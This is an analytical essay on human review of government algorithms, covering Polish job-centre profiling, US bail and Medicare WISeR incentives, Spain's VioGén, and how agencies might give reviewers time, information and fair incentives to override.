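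The Dane County study does not support either side very clearly. The judge did better than a harsh algorithm, but the algorithm's advice did not improve the judge's decisions.

Green's word "reliably" still fits this evidence. An agency cannot assume that its officials will override well just because they are experienced and free to disagree. It has more reason for confidence if they can see and check relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. If they have the same information as the algorithm and five minutes to predict what someone will do, the agency should expect their overrides to make decisions worse until its own data show otherwise.

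An agency that wants to solve the problem by letting only its best reviewers override must first identify them. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 610 cases per judge and still considered their estimates generally too imprecise to judge individuals. Most agencies will have less data, but they can find out whether their reviewers help as a group long before they can tell which ones do.

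## Giving the reviewer the power, time and information to disagree

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could correct a wrong score because they had information that the algorithm lacked and the authority to act on it. Many reviewers lack at least one of these. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that oversight is effective if a person meets all four and not otherwise:

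- Causal power is the means to intervene. A welfare officer has it if she can pay an advance that the model flagged. She lacks it if the payment screen stays locked until a fraud team clears the flag.
- Epistemic access is enough knowledge to recognise a problem and deal with it. An officer who sees only a score cannot tell that it comes from another claimant's record.
- Self-control means being in charge of one's own actions, which tiredness can prevent. An officer on her sixtieth file of the day may click "approve" without taking in what she has read.
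- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. An officer who mainly wants to avoid a row with her manager may see that an output is wrong and let it through.

These conditions are better for explaining why oversight failed than for certifying that it works, because an agency can't know whether a reviewer knows enough until it has measured whether she catches errors. They also overlap, since a reviewer who is short of time knows less about each case and gives it less attention. Her intentions depend largely on blame and pay, but the agency can do a good deal to improve the other three conditions through its software, its caseloads and the information it puts in the file.

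### The Polish job centres

Officials in Poland's job centres could override an algorithm but hardly ever did. The government introduced the system in 2014, when money for training and subsidised jobs was scarce. In 2011, fewer than 13 of every 100 registered unemployed people received any such support. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that about 90 per cent of the unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority, so priority did little to narrow the choice and local staff decided whom to help.

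The new law required job centres to place each unemployed person in one of three groups, called profiles. People in profile I, the most employable, mainly got help finding vacancies. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes. People in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, could use only a few special programmes, which most job centres hardly offered.

The software based each suggested profile on 24 questions. It took the answers to eight of them, such as the person's age, sex and education, from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and chose the answers from fixed lists. The software gave each answer or combination of answers between zero and eight points and combined the points into two scores, for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work. It then compared the result with fixed boundaries to suggest a profile,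 and the counsellor made the final choice.

The ministry had tuned the formula to put 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the other profiles. In 2015 it quietly changed these shares to 70 and 15 per cent. The law called for help "appropriate" to each person's needs, but the formula rationed places. A counsellor who judged needs carefully could therefore easily disagree with the software even when it was working as the ministry intended.

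Few job centre staff in Poland openly overrode the system's suggested profile. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that "just under 1 in 100" decisions were overrides. According to the ministry's own figures for the first half-year, reported in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021), staff accepted 99.4 per cent of the suggested profiles, and in almost a third of job centres nobody changed a single one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues conclude that the system worked almost like automated decision-making in those months, but they think corrections probably became more common later. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the rate at below 4 per cent.

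A 2019 survey makes it hard to believe that the counsellors agreed because the suggestions were good. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one randomly chosen member of staff at each of 190 job centres what they did when a result seemed wrong. Nine per cent never corrected it, 24 per cent usually did not, and only 18 per cent always did. So a third of the staff normally approved profiles they thought were mistaken.

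### Why the counsellors kept quiet

A counsellor who accepted the suggested profile had nothing more to do. If she changed it, she had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. The ministry could also see these changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

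Counsellors were severely short of time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that staff at one short-handed job centre saw 60 to 70 people a day, for about seven minutes each. In December 2014 the national average was 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Typing a justification for two minutes would have increased the time spent on each of those cases by at least half.

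*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Automation bias therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

They also had less open ways to influence the result. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to find work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor said that for a homeless person she would tick "too much competition" if she thought the real problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills if it was hygiene. Another looked for a related problem on the list, such as bad health. A third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

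The system recorded none of this as an override, only a completed questionnaire and a counsellor who agreed with the result. The override rate therefore understated the staff's influence, and nobody could check from the records whether they had used it well, because an inaccurate answer had replaced the real one. They did not always use it kindly. One counsellor steered a homeless man into profile III, and he lost access to nearly every programme.

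Profiling ended for a different reason. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the minister, should have specified what data the system could use. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June, according to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020). Many job centres were already dissatisfied. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 of them, 44.6 per cent said that profiling did not help them to direct support better, and 80.1 per cent wanted the rules changed. After profiling ended, staff could still use the questionnaire as an optional aid, but they could offer any programme to anyone.

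### Four kinds of influence on the reviewer

Earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on a machine, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*. From the Polish case, she identifies four types of factors in the reviewer's surroundings that also shape oversight. The Polish evidence sorts into them roughly like this:

| Type of factor | In the Polish job centres | What an agency could change |
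| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | The law called for help suited to each person, but the formula rationed places | Decide what an override is for |
| Organisation | 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and fear of supervisors | Caseloads, and how managers respond to overrides |
| Professionalism | Some staff always corrected results they thought wrong, and others never did | Training, and a shared standard for when to override |
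| Technology | Fixed answers that left out common problems | A way to record facts that fit none of the answers |

The right remedy depends on which type of problem is causing the trouble. A course on automation bias, for example, would not have given the Polish counsellors more than five minutes per person. Longer interviews would have been of limited help while the questionnaire still had no place to record homelessness.

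### Software that takes options away

The Polish counsellors could at least enter a different profile. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, that recommends whether to detain or release people. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how ICE removed "release" from the possible recommendations by reconfiguring the software, without formally changing the rules. One study that Talbert cites estimated that this cut releases by half. An officer who thought release was right would have had to act against the tool's advice every time.

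Talbert's other example is eCAT, software that the Social Security Administration (SSA) requires its examiners to use for initial decisions on disability claims. It leads the examiner through the five steps of the legal test on a series of screens with required fields. It then produces the official explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals. A regulation sets the five steps, but the software controls the options on each screen and the order in which the examiner considers the evidence.

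In version 9.0, SSA changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently base a decision on rule 204.00, but it did not change the regulation. Talbert worries that when the screens leave out a line of reasoning that the law allows, the examiner cannot include it in the explanation. A court then cannot tell that the reasoning is missing because of the software rather than the examiner's judgement.

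This example is weaker than the ICE one, as Talbert accepts, because eCAT did not remove a possible outcome. SSA also seems to have been trying to prevent a mistake, and Talbert gives no case of an examiner who wanted to reason differently and could not. But his argument suggests something an agency can easily check before it introduces a review screen: whether the reviewer can record every reason the law allows. A free-text field would often be enough, if she has time to use it and whoever hears an appeal will see what she wrote.

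### A time budget

Suppose a reviewer has 60 cases to check in an eight-hour day. She has eight minutes for each, slightly more than the counsellors had at the short-handed Polish job centre. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, because she has to read the file, compare it with the algorithm's inputs and perhaps phone the claimant, she can do only 19 in a day. She must then either leave the other 41 cases unchecked or give all 60 about a third of the time they need.

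An agency can find its own version of the 25-minute figure by timing experienced staff who have no queue waiting. It can usually use its computer system to find out how long reviewers actually spend, as the Polish ministry did.

To compare the choices, suppose that six of the 60 outputs are wrong, and that a full check catches 80 per cent of wrong outputs and adds no new errors.

| Choice | Reviewers needed | Full checks | Wrong outputs caught |
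| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight minutes for every case | 1 | 0 | Unknown, probably few |
| More staff, every case in full | 3.1 | 60 | 4.8 |
| Fewer cases, picked at random | 1 | 19 | 1.5 |
| Four minutes for every case, then full checks of the most doubtful | 1 | 11 | 3.2, if four of the six are among the 11 |

Hiring more staff is the most thorough option, but it triples the cost. Each caught error takes about five hours of work (1,500 minutes divided by 4.8). That may be reasonable when it spares a family a mistaken child-protection investigation. It is harder to justify for an advance of £570, unless a wrongful refusal does harm worth much more than that.

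Checking fewer cases takes less time overall, and each caught error still takes about five hours. But 41 people a day then get an automated decision, which brings legal duties, and the agency should tell them the decision was automated. For minor decisions, this may be better than giving a case eight minutes of attention and calling it human review.

Choosing cases by risk can catch more errors than choosing them at random, but only if the first look is good at spotting likely errors. Looking at all 60 cases for four minutes each takes 240 minutes. A full check takes another 21 minutes per case, so the reviewer has time for 11. If those 11 include four of the six wrong outputs, she catches about twice as many errors as she would by fully checking 19 cases at random. If the first look is no better than guesswork, the 11 will include only about one wrong output, and she would do better to skip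 the first look and check 19 at random.

Reviewers have good reason to do a full check when documents are missing or the file conflicts with the algorithm's inputs. The algorithm's confidence is a poor guide by itself, because it can be high for a wrong result when the algorithm lacks an important fact. The agency should also reserve a few full checks for randomly chosen cases, or it won't learn what the first look misses.

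The agency should probably set the selection rule itself. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of people with a background in computer science or psychology 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 test answers, which is about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check each test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline marks. But they also liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, and a reviewer with a long queue may well do the same. (These were the participants' impressions of the work, so they don't tell us which approach caught the most errors.)

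### Information that could prove the output wrong

A reviewer with enough time still needs something to check the output against. A common idea is to explain the output to her, for example by listing the factors that raised the score. Explanations have some value. Faas and colleagues cite research in which they helped people learn, and participants in their own study wanted to know how the AI reached its decisions.

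But an explanation describes what the algorithm did with its inputs, and the problem is often that the inputs are wrong or incomplete. For the homeless man whose counsellor ticked "too much competition", an accurate explanation of his profile might list competition as one of the reasons. A second official would find that plausible and would not learn that he had no address. Explanations also take time to read, which matters if she has eight minutes. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, adding explanations or tools to the recommendations did not make people significantly more accurate.

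Showing the reviewer information that could contradict the output is probably more useful. She could see the original documents next to the values the algorithm took from them, so a wrong income or a missing report stands out. She should also know which relevant facts the algorithm never considers.

The person affected is another source of information, and often the easiest to consult. The Polish ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its list of answers, so unemployed people could not see or correct what the counsellor had ticked. They also had no right to challenge the profile afterwards. Many of the interviews took place in shared offices without the privacy that the law required, which probably discouraged people from mentioning an illness or a debt.

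The ministry said that secrecy would stop people from manipulating the result. Flaszyńska reports that the questionnaire eventually circulated on the internet, and that some people chose answers that would put them in profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them. But an agency can show someone what it has recorded about him without revealing how many points each answer is worth. He could then point out the mistakes, and the reviewer would not have to search for them.

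### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees the algorithm's recommendation first may read the file mainly for reasons to agree with it. She could instead record a provisional decision based on the file alone, then look at the recommendation and decide whether to change her mind.

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, compares showing reviewers the algorithm's recommendation before and after they make a provisional assessment. In its simulated welfare office, four open-source language models stood in for human reviewers and made 16,070 eligibility decisions, while a mathematical model tracked their attention and their trust in the algorithm. When the recommendation came first, the share of the algorithm's errors they corrected in routine cases was 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points lower, depending on the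 language model.

When the simulated reviewers saw the recommendation first, they depended more on the algorithm in unusual cases if it was more accurate in routine ones. This did not happen when they made their own assessment first. But changing the order and shifting the reviewers' attention did not fully solve the problem, because the shifts in attention did not reliably improve decisions about applicants with missing documents or income from gig work.

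The paper presents these results as hypotheses to test on people, not as estimates of how people behave. A language model doesn't fear a supervisor or hurry to leave work, and it may be much more or much less suggestible than a welfare officer. The bail trial in Dane County suggests some caution about the size of the effect, because the judge agreed with the algorithm only slightly more often after seeing its advice. That trial compared advice with no advice, not early advice with late advice, but an experienced judge may be harder to sway than the simulated reviewers.

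Even if provisional decisions have only a small effect on people, they show the agency how its staff decide without the algorithm. They also make agreement more informative, since a reviewer who reached the same answer independently has done more than approve the algorithm's.

The main drawback is that people who have to weigh the evidence for themselves take longer, as Benk and Miller's participants did. If the agency doesn't give reviewers this extra time, they will probably enter whatever provisional answer is quickest. Independence can also do harm when the algorithm is very accurate and the reviewer has no extra information, because she may stick to a wrong first answer.

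The argument for deciding first is therefore strongest where staff have information that the algorithm lacks, as at a child-protection hotline. Elsewhere, an agency could start with a random one in ten cases. The reviewer with 60 cases a day would then spend 25 minutes on each of six cases and have about six minutes for each of the other 54.

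## Making it no costlier to disagree than to agree

A reviewer with enough time and information may still approve an output that she thinks is wrong. A third of the Polish job centre staff normally did so, partly because they feared their supervisors. Writing the reviewer's choice as a small calculation helps show which pressures matter most and what an agency could do about them.

### What the reviewer stands to lose

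Suppose a reviewer has read a file and thinks there is a chance q that the output is wrong. If she accepts a wrong output, she can expect an amount of blame A. If she overrides a right one, she can expect blame O. Overriding also takes some extra work, e, whether or not she turns out to be right. On average, accepting costs her q × A, and overriding costs her (1 − q) × O + e. Overriding therefore pays only if:

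q > (e + O) ÷ (A + O)

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The official in the model looks after her own interests, though real officials also care about the people in their files.

| Situation | A | O | e | How sure she must be that the output is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides attract most of the blame | 2 | 10 | 1 | 92% |
| The agency removes the extra work | 2 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
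| The agency protects honest overrides instead | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| The agency does both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Both mistakes attract heavy blame, and the extra work remains | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
| Hardly anyone notices accepted errors | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | She never overrides |

Cutting the paperwork makes little difference while the blame stays unequal. The last row is the most worrying because, whenever e is larger than A, the certainty needed to disagree exceeds 100 per cent, so a self-interested reviewer approves even outputs that she knows are wrong. This may be quite common, because accepted errors often go unnoticed. If a caseworker refuses an honest claimant because of a high fraud score, the agency will probably never find out about the mistake unless the claimant complains.

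Equal blame is a sensible default, but it isn't always right when one mistake does more harm than the other. If the two do equal harm, the agency wants its reviewer to override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If refusing an honest claimant is six times as bad as paying a dishonest one, she should override a refusal whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in seven. To get her to do that, the agency would have to make A six times as large as O and remove the extra work.

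### When only one choice needs a reason

The extra work of overriding the algorithm varies widely between schemes. The Polish counsellors had to type a justification, although their interviews lasted only about five minutes. In Kentucky, court officers describe each arrest to a judge by phone. The judge could override a bail recommendation with a few spoken words, such as "flight risk", according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025).

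After Kentucky began advising judges in June 2011 not to demand money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share of these defendants granted bail without having to pay rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. Judges were still overriding the advice in roughly half of these cases, while Polish job centre staff changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles. Paperwork can't explain the whole difference, because judges have far more standing than job centre staff and the new advice was much more lenient than the judges' usual practice. But Kentucky's experience suggests that a duty to give reasons need not prevent overrides if giving one takes only a few seconds.

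Disagreeing with a tool can also take more work because of the tool's purpose. Britain's Home Office has software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next immigration action for officials to consider. The Home Office told the ICO that the programme aims to give staff more time for casework by reducing the time they spend searching for the next record. An official who rejects a recommendation may have to do some of that searching herself, even if she doesn't have to explain her decision. Requiring a written reason to reject a recommendation, but only one click to accept it, would add to the difference in work.

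### Who gets the blame

Albright used the Kentucky reform to test whether recommendations influence judges by giving them new information about the defendant or by protecting them from blame. Before the reform, officers could already tell judges whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The reform did not change the risk calculation but added the advice about money. If advice only conveyed information, this addition should not have changed judges' decisions.

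Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases. Lenient bail did not become more common for high-risk defendants, for whom the state gave no advice, as it did for everyone else. Some judges had not been hearing the risk levels before the reform made this compulsory, so new information could explain part of the rise. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the advice itself made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Judges also became about 15 percentage points more lenient with people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though they hardly needed a score to see that these people were low-risk.

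Albright thinks the results fit the blame explanation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature advised the release. In the model, the advice lowers A, so the judge has to be surer that the advice is wrong before overriding it. The same mechanism could encourage rubber-stamping, but in Kentucky it helped the state achieve what it wanted.

However, the study did not measure blame, only judges' decisions. Judges may also have complied because the legislature had made its wishes clear, or because they now had to give a reason, however short, for disagreeing. Albright's evidence that officials suffer for departing from advice is anecdotal. One example is a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics objected partly that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

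Elections provide better evidence about blame, because they change how much a mistake can hurt the judge without changing the facts of the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra agreement seems to have done little for public safety.

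Judges are influenced by more than blame, though. If blame were all that mattered to them, they would rarely override advice to detain someone, because the public can see a crime by a person they released but can't see that a jailed person was harmless. But in the mid-Atlantic city and in Dane County, judges overrode harsh advice far more often than lenient advice. Presumably they also wanted to avoid jailing people needlessly, or thought the algorithm was too harsh.

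### The Spanish police and VioGén

In Spain, police use an algorithm called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or ex-partner will be attacked again. An officer answers questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, and VioGén calculates a risk level. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest levels, and at the highest they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her house.

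The police train officers to overrule VioGén when the evidence warrants it, but officers accept its scores about 95 per cent of the time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Fear of blame could explain this. After an attack, an officer who accepted a low score can say he followed the official assessment, while one who lowered a high score would have no such defence. Raising a score adds to the police's work, because it commits them to more protection. The unit in Malaga alone deals with about ten reports of gender violence a day, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

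The scores may also have been good enough to deserve 95 per cent agreement, even though, since 2007, partners or ex-partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The investigation found that 55 of 98 women in a judicial review of such killings had scores of negligible or low risk. But about 85 per cent of the women in active cases in November 2024 were in the low-risk categories, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If the two groups are roughly comparable, women with higher scores were several times as likely to be killed as women with lower ones, which gives an officer some reason to take the score seriously.

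The labels may be more of a problem than the ranking. About 8 per cent of women whom VioGén placed at "negligible" risk reported further harm. An officer who reads "negligible" may well assume a much smaller chance, which in the model would lower his q even before he considered blame. To find out whether officers are rubber-stamping, one would need to know how often they raised the risk level, both for women who later came to harm and for women who did not.

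### Why a better algorithm can mean less checking

The calculation so far leaves out the effort of reading the file properly. Suppose a full check takes the reviewer one unit of effort and finds 80 per cent of wrong outputs, and that she expects ten units of blame for each wrong output she lets through. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, a check spares her p × 0.8 × 10 units of blame on average, so it is worth her effort only if more than 12.5 per cent of outputs are wrong.

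If the agency's algorithm gets 20 per cent of 10,000 cases wrong, the reviewer checks them all and catches 1,600 of the 2,000 errors, which leaves 400. The agency then buys a better algorithm that gets 5 per cent wrong. Checking is no longer worth her effort, so she stops, and all 500 errors get through, 100 more than before.

A bigger improvement would have solved the problem, because an algorithm that got 3 per cent wrong would have left only 300 errors even with no checks. The danger is greatest when an algorithm is accurate enough to discourage checking but still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

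At a 5 per cent error rate, the agency would have to raise the blame for a missed error from 10 units to 25 to get the reviewer to check everything. It could do this without harsher punishments by finding more of the errors she misses, since she has little to fear from mistakes that nobody discovers. It could also make checks easier or direct her to the riskiest files. The language models in the simulated welfare office showed a similar tendency. But professional pride motivates people as well as dislike of blame, so the effect on them may be much weaker than this calculation suggests.

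### Medicare's payments for refusals

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, has been testing a scheme called WISeR in six states since January 2026. The scheme applies to services that Medicare considers vulnerable to waste and fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. Six private companies do the reviews with the help of AI and similar tools, and a clinician must confirm each refusal.

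The companies earn money from refusals and nothing from approvals. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the formula. Suppose Medicare typically spends $1,000 on a treatment in the area and refused 10 per cent of such claims as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS reduces the $1,000 by 10 per cent, because Medicare was already making those savings, and pays the company a quarter of the remaining $900, or $225, for each refusal that stands.

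A company with a poor quality score loses at most 10 per cent of its payments, so the $225 would fall to $202.50. A company that dropped from the best quality band to the worst could make up the loss by increasing its standing refusals by one ninth. Doctors whose requests succeed at least 90 per cent of the time can also become exempt from review, after which the company earns nothing from refusing their requests. (It would probably have earned little from them anyway.)

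CMS argues that its design discourages wrong refusals. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each new review but can earn only one payment. It also loses the payment if the doctor or patient wins on resubmission or appeal. CMS audits decisions and can withhold pay or expel a company for poor performance. These deterrents work only if someone challenges the refusal or an auditor finds the mistake. If the doctor gives up and no auditor looks at the case, the company earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a right one.

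Each time the clinician overrides a proposed refusal, her employer loses a possible payment. The guide has no rule on how companies pay their clinicians. A company could shield them from its own incentive with a fixed salary, or pass that incentive on through bonuses and targets. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a newsletter article hostile to WISeR, quotes CMS's actuary as warning that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

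The early results are worrying but hard to interpret. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued to obtain CMS's records, reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS sent warning letters or demands for information to four of the six companies during those three months, but many of its complaints were about delays and missing paperwork.

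Doctors also provided fewer of the targeted services. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which found that over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15 per cent and the other services by 19.5 per cent in the six states, relative to the rest of the country. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped requesting approval or were still waiting for a decision.

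None of this evidence isolates the effect of pay. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could be partly justified. One company, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, and a company intent on refusing requests would be unlikely to do that. It is also unclear how much the AI contributes. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an anonymous engineer at one of the companies said that the AI performs much like text-analysis software that insurers have used for decades. He also claimed that CMS staff make the final decisions, which doesn't match the process in CMS's guide.

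### Reforms that would even out the costs

An agency could require reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the algorithm, which would remove the difference in paperwork. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's rule in *Loomis* works somewhat like this, because a judge has to explain which other factors support the sentence even if it agrees with the score. But if typing a reason takes two minutes, a reviewer with 60 cases a day would spend two hours on it, and would probably start pasting the same sentence into every approval.

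The agency should still ask officials why they override the algorithm, because their reasons help it learn which facts the algorithm misses. But it would do better to ask each official for a provisional decision and the reason for it before she sees the algorithm's output. She will then have done most of the writing whether or not she ends up disagreeing.

Protecting honest overrides would lower O. The agency could promise not to discipline a reviewer for an override that turns out badly, as long as she recorded a reason that made sense on the evidence she had. Wisconsin's corrections department gives its staff some protection by telling them to expect some disagreement with COMPAS. But managers cannot protect an elected judge from voters. Protection also works only if careless approvals have some consequence. In the model, a reviewer who faces no blame for anything still accepts every output,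 because accepting is less work.

Speed targets raise e, because the time an override takes counts against the reviewer. But abolishing deadlines would hurt people who are waiting. EFF's records include a WISeR request that went unanswered for 83 days, and doctors described patients in severe pain. An agency can set deadlines for the office as a whole, hire enough staff to meet them, and give each reviewer credit for the work a case needs. In the earlier example, a full check of 25 minutes would count as about three eight-minute cases. Reviewers should get this credit whatever the check's result, because otherwise they would gain by overriding.

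Medicare already pays some contractors in a way that doesn't depend on refusals. Hanson notes that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid the cost of their reviews instead of a share of savings. This gives them less reason to look for the waste that CMS wanted WISeR to find. An agency that wants to keep a financial incentive could reward correct approvals as well as correct refusals, with an independent panel judging which decisions were correct.

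Relying on penalties alone would be difficult. Suppose that doctors get 40 per cent of wrong refusals reversed, and that auditors check 5 per cent of all refusals and recognise every wrong one. In the $225 example, a wrong refusal earns the company $135 on average. To cancel that gain, the penalty for each wrong refusal the auditors find would have to be $2,700, twelve times the original payment.

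No study seems to have tested these reforms directly. Albright's study tested what happens when a state introduces a recommendation, and the election study tested closer public scrutiny. Neither compared officials who had to justify both choices with officials who had to justify only their overrides, and neither tested protection from blame. CMS could have tested the effect of pay in WISeR by giving some of the companies a fixed fee, but it uses the same 25 per cent rate for every service and area. The case for the reforms therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on what happened where the reforms were absent.

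### When an override should cost something

Many overrides do harm, which is the argument against making them easy. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, and they would probably have made better decisions if overriding it had taken more effort.

In the model, a cost discourages the overrides that the reviewer is least sure about. If A and O are both 10, raising the cost, e, from zero to six raises the certainty she needs from 50 to 80 per cent. This helps most if her confident overrides are the ones that are usually right. If confident reviewers are wrong as often as unsure ones, the cost prevents good and bad overrides alike. That would still have been an improvement in the mid-Atlantic city, where bad overrides were common, although it would have held back the few judges who beat the algorithm. It would do harm in a child-protection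 office where staff mostly override well.

Allegheny County is more selective about when disagreeing takes extra work. Hotline staff need a supervisor's agreement to close a call that the software labels "mandatory", but not to investigate a low-scoring call. The extra step therefore applies where a mistaken override could leave a child in danger. Overrides were still not rare, and staff corrected scores that were too high only at the top of the range. The second opinion may have helped, but nobody compared the county's decisions with and without it.

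A supervisor is also more useful than a form, because she can notice something the reviewer missed. But if she fears blame herself, she may refuse every override to be safe. The county's rule could then end up enforcing the score, and families could go through investigations that neither official thought necessary.

An agency can avoid some of the burden of disagreeing with an algorithm by requiring an extra step for the more harmful decision, whether or not the algorithm recommended it. WISeR does this by requiring a clinician to confirm every refusal, although its payments encourage refusals. In a fraud office that considers refusing an honest claimant the worse mistake, a caseworker would need a second signature to refuse an advance, but could pay an advance on her own authority even if the model had flagged it.

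## Testing the review before launch and checking it in use

An agency that gives its reviewers time, information and fair incentives may still be wrong about how they will behave. It can test this before anyone is affected by having officials work with the algorithm on old or invented cases. In 2022, Green reported that no existing policy required agencies to test how people would use an algorithm, though several required them to assess its accuracy and fairness in advance.

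### The procedure

1. Lay people use the algorithm in an online or laboratory experiment, so that the agency can find obvious problems and try out remedies.
2. The officials who will do the work use it in a similar experiment, with the remedies that worked best.
3. The agency compares the officials' results with a pass mark that it wrote down before their trial began.
4. If the review passes, the agency launches the system and keeps measuring.

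Green proposed the first, second and fourth steps. He starts with lay people because they are quicker to recruit in large numbers, which lets an agency compare several designs, such as showing the recommendation before or after a provisional decision. He accepts that an agency could start with its officials instead, so the trial with lay people is the one to drop if money is short.

Green would allow an agency to use an algorithm only if the trials "suggest" that it will improve human decisions and that people can oversee it as intended. He leaves the meaning of "improve" to the context and does not say how large the improvement must be, how certain the agency must be of it, or what should happen if accuracy rises but fairness falls. An agency that has already paid for the software could probably argue that almost any result suggests improvement.

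The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, calls for a documented test plan when people check an AI system's accuracy. The plan should include a sample size, target accuracy rates and an acceptable tolerance. An agency could write the same kind of plan for testing its reviewers.

Suppose that staff without the algorithm get 120 of 1,000 test cases wrong, the algorithm alone gets 90 wrong, and staff with the algorithm get 80 wrong. The improvement over staff alone is four percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.4 to 6.6. The improvement over the algorithm alone is one point, which could easily be chance. These results would show that the algorithm helps staff, but not that staff improve on the algorithm. The agency has to decide beforehand which it needs to show. It should also set a minimum share of the algorithm's errors that staff must catch,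 and a limit on how much worse the results may be for any one group.

Green puts the burden of proof on the agency, so it makes sense to apply the pass mark to the cautious end of the interval instead of the average. This also gives the agency a reason to run a trial large enough to be informative.

### Three studies of a Dutch school board

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) gave the same task first to members of the public and then to civil servants. Participants acted as board members of an invented Dutch high school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. Ordinary citizens can sit on such boards in the Netherlands. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance.

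The researchers told a random half of the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. They told everyone the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. If people defer to algorithms more than to human experts, more of the algorithm group should have let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

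| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences in the first two studies could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely than the consultants to follow the algorithm.

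The second and third studies also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For a random half of the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname. Among members of the public of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent let her go when her surname was Moroccan, compared with 8.6 per cent when it was Dutch. Among civil servants, 5.0 per cent let her go when her surname was Moroccan and 8.3 per cent when it was Dutch. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants made no clear difference in either study.

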